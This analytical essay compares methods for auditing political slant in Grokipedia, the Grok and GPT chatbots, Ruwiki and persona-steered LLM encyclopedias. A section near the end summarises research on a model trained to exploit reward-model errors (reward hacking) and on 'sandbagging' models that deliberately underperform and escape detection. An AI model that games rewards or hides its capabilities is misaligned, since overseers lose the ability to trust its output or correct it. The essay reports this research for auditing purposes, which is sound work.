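Among answers that chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok the Republican 92%. With refusals included, Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its answers. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. Parikh says simple prompts got the apps to answer anyway, with similar recommendations.

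Musk's heavy spending on Republican candidates doesn't by itself show that he caused Grok's result. GPT's result was even more one-sided, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given money to both parties, so a large partisan lean can evidently exist without an owner who obviously wants it.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok used a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok more often looked for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked for their positions on health care and abortion. Grok was more likely than GPT to research both candidates, and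 more likely to pick the Democrat when the Republican had a serious scandal.

Convovo then turned search off and tested 30 races. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three races. A larger test covered all 479 races, asked about each race three times, and also listed the candidates and their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

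Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is already in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while Grok's depends mainly on what it searches for and finds. The claim about GPT is well supported, but the claim about Grok is less certain, because a refusal to answer from memory doesn't show what Grok would have chosen. A model with conservative leanings might refuse to answer from memory and also prefer conservative voter guides when it can search. Giving each model the pages the other had found would show how much the sources matter. The same test would be useful for encyclopedia articles, since Grok uses search to write those too.

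Convovo also noticed about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) in each request to Grok, equivalent to roughly 900 English words. The researchers had not written them and could neither read nor remove them. Begeek reasonably raises the possibility of hidden instructions, but these need not be political. Directions for using a search tool could easily be that long, and comparing the token count with search on and off would help test this explanation. Without the text, the extra tokens show only that developers who believe they are using Grok without a system prompt may be wrong.

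### What xAI discloses about Grokipedia

xAI has been more open about the chatbot's prompts than about the encyclopedia's. In August 2026, DiResta and Robertson called the edit logs the only substantial public window into how Grokipedia governs its content.

| Record | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| How Grok wrote the first articles | Musk's summary on a podcast |
| Prompts for writing and reviewing | Nothing official, and one apparent leak |
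| Rules for choosing sources | Nothing beyond the citations themselves |
| Suggested edits | A log with Grok's decisions and feedback, some of it later altered |
| Rewrites outside the suggestion system | No announcement; archived copies show some of the changes |
| Staff or owner intervention | No record |

The last two rows matter most for finding out whether Musk has interfered. He could have articles changed through a new prompt or a mass rewrite, and neither would appear as a suggestion in the log. The log could show no bias in how suggestions were handled even if the articles were slanted from the start.

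Publishing the prompts would help, though the July 2025 incident shows why outsiders would want a way to check them. xAI could let researchers rerun the published prompt on the same version of Grok with the same sources. If the site's articles were consistently more favorable to Musk than the reruns, something other than the published prompt would have to be causing the difference.

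## Testing the methods where the steering is known

Outsiders can't check their methods against the right answer for Grokipedia, because xAI keeps the records that would contain it. They can test the methods where the tilt is known, such as on encyclopedias that exist to follow a government's line, or on language models that researchers have slanted on purpose using published methods. If a method misses the tilt in these cases, finding nothing in Grokipedia is weaker evidence that it has no tilt.

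### How researchers found the changes in Ruwiki

Ruwiki is a copy of the Russian-language Wikipedia whose editors alter it to comply with Russian law. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, founded it, and it went online in June 2023. He stated its purpose openly, so nobody has to infer it from the articles. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,925,452 Ruwiki pages with the originals, using data from May to September 2023.

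Wikipedia's software gives every saved version of a page an ID number, and Ruwiki copied these numbers along with the text. If the latest Ruwiki version of a page also appears in Wikipedia's history, the page is an exact copy, though perhaps an old one. Otherwise, someone at Ruwiki has changed it. The researchers then compared Ruwiki's text with the last version that the two sites shared. Comparing the two current pages would have been easier but misleading, because it would have attributed to Ruwiki everything that Wikipedia's own editors had changed since the copy.

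Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75% of all pages, and another 0.92% were unavailable. They had changed the wording on only 0.96%. The other changed pages differed in things like tags, references or formatting.

These shares are small, but the changed pages were popular. Pages with altered wording received about 9.6% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. A random sample of 1,000 articles would include about 10 that Ruwiki had reworded, while a random sample of 1,000 page views would include about 96 views of such articles. An auditor who samples articles at random could easily conclude that Ruwiki is a faithful copy.

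To sort the changes by subject, Trokhymovych and colleagues had a language model summarise each one, grouped the summaries by meaning, and had the model reassign those that didn't fit their group.

| Kind of change | Share of classified changes |
|---|---|
| Moving occupied places from Ukraine to Russia | 24% |
| Replacing terms such as "war" and "invasion" | 11% |
| Rewording or removing mentions of sanctions | 8% |
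| Updating templates, age labels and other metadata | 30% |
| Removing a notice that asks editors to take care | 10% |
| Adding Russian legal tags to pages on medicines | 5% |
| LGBT rights and history | Under 1% |
| Other | 10% |

The first three rows concern the war in Ukraine and make up about 44% of the total. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of the pages that relate to both Ukraine and Russia. Many of the edits were tiny. One changed the location of a lake in the Dnipro delta from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia". The original article on Vladimir Samokish said he was under international sanctions "due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine", while Ruwiki's version says only that he is on the sanctions lists, which is still true but leaves out the reason.

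Ruwiki's editors also changed the sources, most often adding websites of the Russian government and the occupation administrations and frequently deleting Ukrainian government ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), an independent Russian newspaper, traced much of the censorship to a single account, Beginner6767, which began editing in late June 2023 and cut information from several articles a day. The account also removed links to independent outlets, including Novaya Gazeta Europe.

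About 53% of Ruwiki's edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. This could mean that paid staff did the work, although the gap may also exist because Russian Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones. The timing is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what else is known about the site.

### Ruwiki and Grokipedia side by side

In the week Grokipedia launched, Meduza's *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025) compared how the two encyclopedias treat a few political subjects. Ruwiki calls the war "Hostilities in Ukraine" and defines it as Russia's indirect confrontation with the United States and NATO. Grokipedia's article said Russia had started a full-scale invasion. Its second sentence also gave Russia's stated aims, such as "denazifying" Ukraine, without noting that the claims behind them were false.

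Grokipedia's article on transgender people was further from Wikipedia's than Ruwiki's was. Ruwiki had mostly copied the Russian Wikipedia article and removed some sentences, including one that said transgender identity is not a disease. Grokipedia's article repeatedly suggested that transgender identity is a "social contagion". Musk has strong views on this subject, so the result fits owner influence, but it also fits a reliance on conservative sources.

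A single omission can easily point to the wrong owner. Ruwiki's article on Vladimir Putin is fawning, but it mentions the International Criminal Court's warrant for his arrest. Grokipedia's was less fawning but left the warrant out. Anyone judging by the warrant alone would guess that the Kremlin controlled Grokipedia, not Ruwiki. A missing fact can still be a sign of steering, as critics suggested about Musk's own biography.

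Ruwiki was also harsher on Donald Trump than Grokipedia. It mentioned his criminal conviction in the second sentence and had a section on his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, which Grokipedia did not mention. Ruwiki's editors had little reason to protect Trump. One would expect this result from steering, since each encyclopedia was gentler with the president closer to its owner or sponsor. But Meduza picked the subjects because they were politically charged, and four subjects are too few to establish a pattern.

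### Chinese encyclopedias and the problem of who is responsible

BaiduWiki looks more like Grokipedia, because AI did much of the work of producing it. The Chinese search company Baidu launched it in January 2026 as an international version of Baidu Baike, its Chinese-language encyclopedia, whose content has to meet the Chinese government's requirements. According to Hiru News, it started with a million entries in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Japanese, translated with the help of several AI agents.

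Nobody appears to have published an audit of BaiduWiki. It would make a good test because its slant could come from three places: the Chinese article, the choice of articles to translate, or the translation. Baidu Baike has more than 30 million articles, so Baidu left out far more than it included. The Chinese originals are public, so an auditor could compare each translation with its original. If a criticism of a Chinese official appeared in the original but not in the English version, it would have been removed in translation. Grokipedia has no such intermediate text, so an auditor can only compare Wikipedia's article with Grok's.

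Even where everyone agrees that censorship exists, it can be hard to tell who did it. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013) matched articles across Chinese Wikipedia and two other Chinese encyclopedias, Baidu Baike and Hudong. Citizen Lab warned that shared oversight of these sites makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a missing passage. The government, the company or a cautious volunteer could have removed it.

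Volunteers sometimes accept such limits knowingly. Fast Company reports that mainland Chinese editors whom the Wikimedia Foundation had banned were building their own copy of Chinese Wikipedia, which would have to obey government censors to be accessible in China. The resulting slant would be deliberate, but it would come from the law rather than the editors' opinions. Similarly, an xAI engineer might keep an article friendly to Musk because it seems prudent, without Musk having asked.

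*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cautions that differences between Wikipedia and encyclopedias like Baidu Baike or Ruwiki may be trivial findings, since these sites adopt different policies on purpose. Those deliberate policy differences make the sites poor evidence about Wikipedia but useful for testing a detector.

### Slanting a model on purpose

Human editors made the changes in Ruwiki. The best-measured example of slant that comes from a model is an experiment in *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski's project in which language models write encyclopedias from memory. They ran each of three models (GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) under three personas set in the system prompt: scientific and neutral, left-leaning, and conservative. Each model wrote about 1,000 articles per persona on each of three topics: ancient Babylon and two contested topics, the American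 civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia.

Saeed and Razniewski then counted words from 24 lists suited to the topics and compared articles on the same subjects. Three pairs of personas, 24 lists and nine combinations of model and topic give

3 × 24 × 9 = 648

comparisons. With so many, a few would look significant by chance, so they used a much stricter threshold than usual. Thirty-seven comparisons still passed, all in the expected direction. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 content words than the conservative one, which wrote more about development. On civil rights, the left-leaning persona used 4.6 more progressive terms per 1,000. The political differences disappeared on Babylon.

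The persona hardly changed the articles' accuracy. For the same model and topic, the share of checkable claims supported by the evidence differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas. So a short instruction can slant an encyclopedia with little effect on its accuracy, and a fact-checker would have found little wrong with either version.

These effects are lower limits in one sense, because the word lists can't detect changes in order or emphasis. They also come from instructions that named a political side. An instruction to distrust the media, like the one in the Grok chatbot's prompt in July 2025, might have a weaker or uneven effect.

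A prompt can tilt a model's answers without telling it what to think. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* found that models shifted their answers about Brazilian politics toward the user's side when the prompt said whether the user was on the left or the right. If xAI's prompt described Grokipedia's readers as people who distrust Wikipedia, Grok might tailor its articles to them without any instruction about politics.

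*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on selected examples, can also shift a model's political leanings. Koch and Posztos cite a 2024 paper by David Rozado for this. Fine-tuning has been studied less than the leanings models already have, and Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues note in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* that few studies have examined whether such leanings can be actively controlled. Fine-tuning is harder for an outsider to trace than a prompt, because a company can publish an honest, balanced prompt for a model it has already trained to lean one way.

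### Whether models share their creators' politics

If companies pass their politics on to their models, models from different companies and countries should lean differently. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, using 19 models and 3,991 politically prominent people. They asked each model to describe a person, using a prompt that didn't mention politics. In a new conversation, they gave the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the writer seemed to view that person. They repeated this in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported.

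The models' leanings broadly matched their origins. Western models were more favorable toward people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Chinese models were more critical of China's critics. Among American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were furthest apart. Gemini was more favorable toward people with progressive values, and Grok toward those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

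The result for Grok in the preprint *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) is weaker evidence of Musk's influence than it appears. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Anthropic's founders are not known to share Musk's politics. The study included only five American companies, so Grok would have a one-in-five chance of landing at the conservative end if the order were random. The study also tested Grok 1.5, which predates all the known changes to the chatbot's prompt.

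Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models' ratings could come from how they write or how they judge. Having one fixed panel of judges rate all the descriptions would separate these two causes.

Training text can also make a model's views match those of its country of origin. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Each model has the same creator in both languages, so the creator's intentions are unlikely to explain the difference. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that such media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web text that models might learn from. A company that trained on this text without considering its source would end up with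 a model that sounded like the government.

Buyl and colleagues think that training text in different languages is only part of the explanation, because the region a model comes from also matters. They suggest that companies' design choices, such as which texts they select and how they fine-tune, contribute too. But they say they did not try to identify causes, and a design choice can affect a model's politics without anyone intending it.

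### Searching for a hidden aim

Some AI safety researchers have turned this into a contest, in which one team trains a hidden aim into a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that companies use to train models. One supposed error was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only question the model and failed.

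Only one team lacked access, which is a small sample. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be that team. Still, the result makes sense, because searching the training data is a much more direct way to learn what someone taught a model. But access doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models had learned to do badly on purpose, and the investigators could not reliably tell them from honest ones, even using the models' internals.

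People who audit Grokipedia can read the articles but, unlike the fourth team, can't question the system that wrote them. However, they have some idea what to look for because Musk's opinions are public, while the fourth team had none.

### The missing control

Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia in its writer, sources and instructions. The test with other companies' models could separate the effects of these three differences if every model wrote the same articles from the same sources and instructions.

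Suppose that a group of Grokipedia biographies leans 0.13 further right than Wikipedia's. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Who writes | Sources | Instructions | Lean relative to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' models | Those that Wikipedia cites | The researchers' | 0.03 |
| Other companies' models | Those that Grokipedia cites | The researchers' | 0.09 |
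| Grok | Those that Grokipedia cites | The researchers' | 0.10 |
| Grokipedia's published articles | Those that Grokipedia cites | xAI's | 0.13 |

The first row shows a shift of 0.03, which occurs when any language model writes the article. Changing the sources adds 0.06, and changing the model to Grok adds 0.01. The last 0.03 would come from xAI's instructions or edits, or from something else the researchers couldn't copy, such as an older version of Grok or pages that Grok read but did not cite. The sources matter most in this example, so the next question would be why Grok chose them.

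The control would also settle a question that Koch and Posztos had to leave open, which is whether other companies' models would amplify politicians' ideology as much as Grok does. If they did so from the same sources, amplification would have nothing to do with Musk. The test would be fairly cheap. The lean shifts of Republicans in their February sample had a standard deviation of about 0.11, judging by the published confidence interval. If two versions of a biography differ by a similarly variable amount, a study needs about

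8 × (0.11 / 0.03)² ≈ 108

politicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. Each model should write every biography several times to average out chance variation.

*LLMPEDIA* comes closest to this design. Saeed and Razniewski have published their prompts, articles and code, so anyone who doubts the persona results can read the persona instruction, remove it and run the program again. But their models use no sources, and each model's subjects come from links in its earlier articles. In the large general runs, only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three models' encyclopedias, so a study of slant would need a fixed list of subjects.

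Their comparison with Grokipedia gives some idea of what a control can add. They took the topics of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that Grokipedia also covers, and extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia and LLMPEDIA article. Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims and 0.8% of LLMPEDIA's, and the rates were almost the same when they checked against other reputable websites. So the errors expected of a language model, even one without a search tool, don't fully explain Grokipedia's. The test doesn't measure neutrality or omissions. Grokipedia's articles were also more than three times as long as LLMPEDIA's, so they probably contained more obscure claims.

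### Which methods would have caught the known cases

Nobody has run the full set of Grokipedia audits on Ruwiki or on LLMPEDIA's personas, but we can still get a fair idea of how each method would have performed from what it measures.

| Method | Ruwiki's changes | Left-leaning and conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
| Matching page histories | Caught them | Can't be used, as there is no earlier version |
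| Similarity of meaning | Would miss most small edits | Would show differences but not their direction |
| Left-right ratings of news outlets | Would miss the government websites | Can't be used, as the models wrote from memory |
| Lists of partisan words | American lists would miss them | Caught them, with lists made for each topic |
| Checking facts | Would catch moved borders but not omissions | Missed them |
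| LLM judge | Might catch rewritten articles, but few small edits | Would probably catch strong cases |
| Comparing subjects with the sponsor's interests | Caught them | Would show only that contested topics changed |

The methods that worked best on Ruwiki used its page histories and its sponsor's known interests. A left-right scale would have been nearly useless, because placing Donetsk in Russia is neither a Democratic nor a Republican position.

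The concentration of Ruwiki's changes on one subject was also easy to see because its editors had left more than 97% of pages alone. Grok rewrote a large part of Grokipedia, including articles on German towns, so heavy rewriting of political articles stands out much less. *What did Elon change?* argues that the edits to controversial articles suggest an ideological bent in Grok's instructions. That may be right, but the evidence is much less clear than it was for Ruwiki.

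A method that called every encyclopedia slanted would catch all of these cases, so a fair test also needs texts that nobody steered. LLMPEDIA has some. When Saeed and Razniewski had their models use the same personas to write about quantum physics and the manga series *One Piece*, only six comparisons were significant. Researchers could give an LLM judge a mix of unlabeled neutral, left-leaning and conservative articles and count how often it flags the neutral ones. Nobody seems to have done this for the judges that rated Grokipedia.

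Ruwiki is also a reason to examine Grokipedia's near-copies of Wikipedia articles, the half of the site that most audits pass over. Ruwiki's editors mostly left articles intact except for a changed phrase or a removed sentence. Edits like that would barely change the near-copies' average scores. Researchers could search Wikipedia's page histories for the version that each near-copy most resembles and list every sentence that Grok removed or reworded. If Grok removed sentences about Tesla's recalls or Musk's lawsuits more often than sentences about those of similar companies and people, that would be better evidence of steering than a small difference in average scores.
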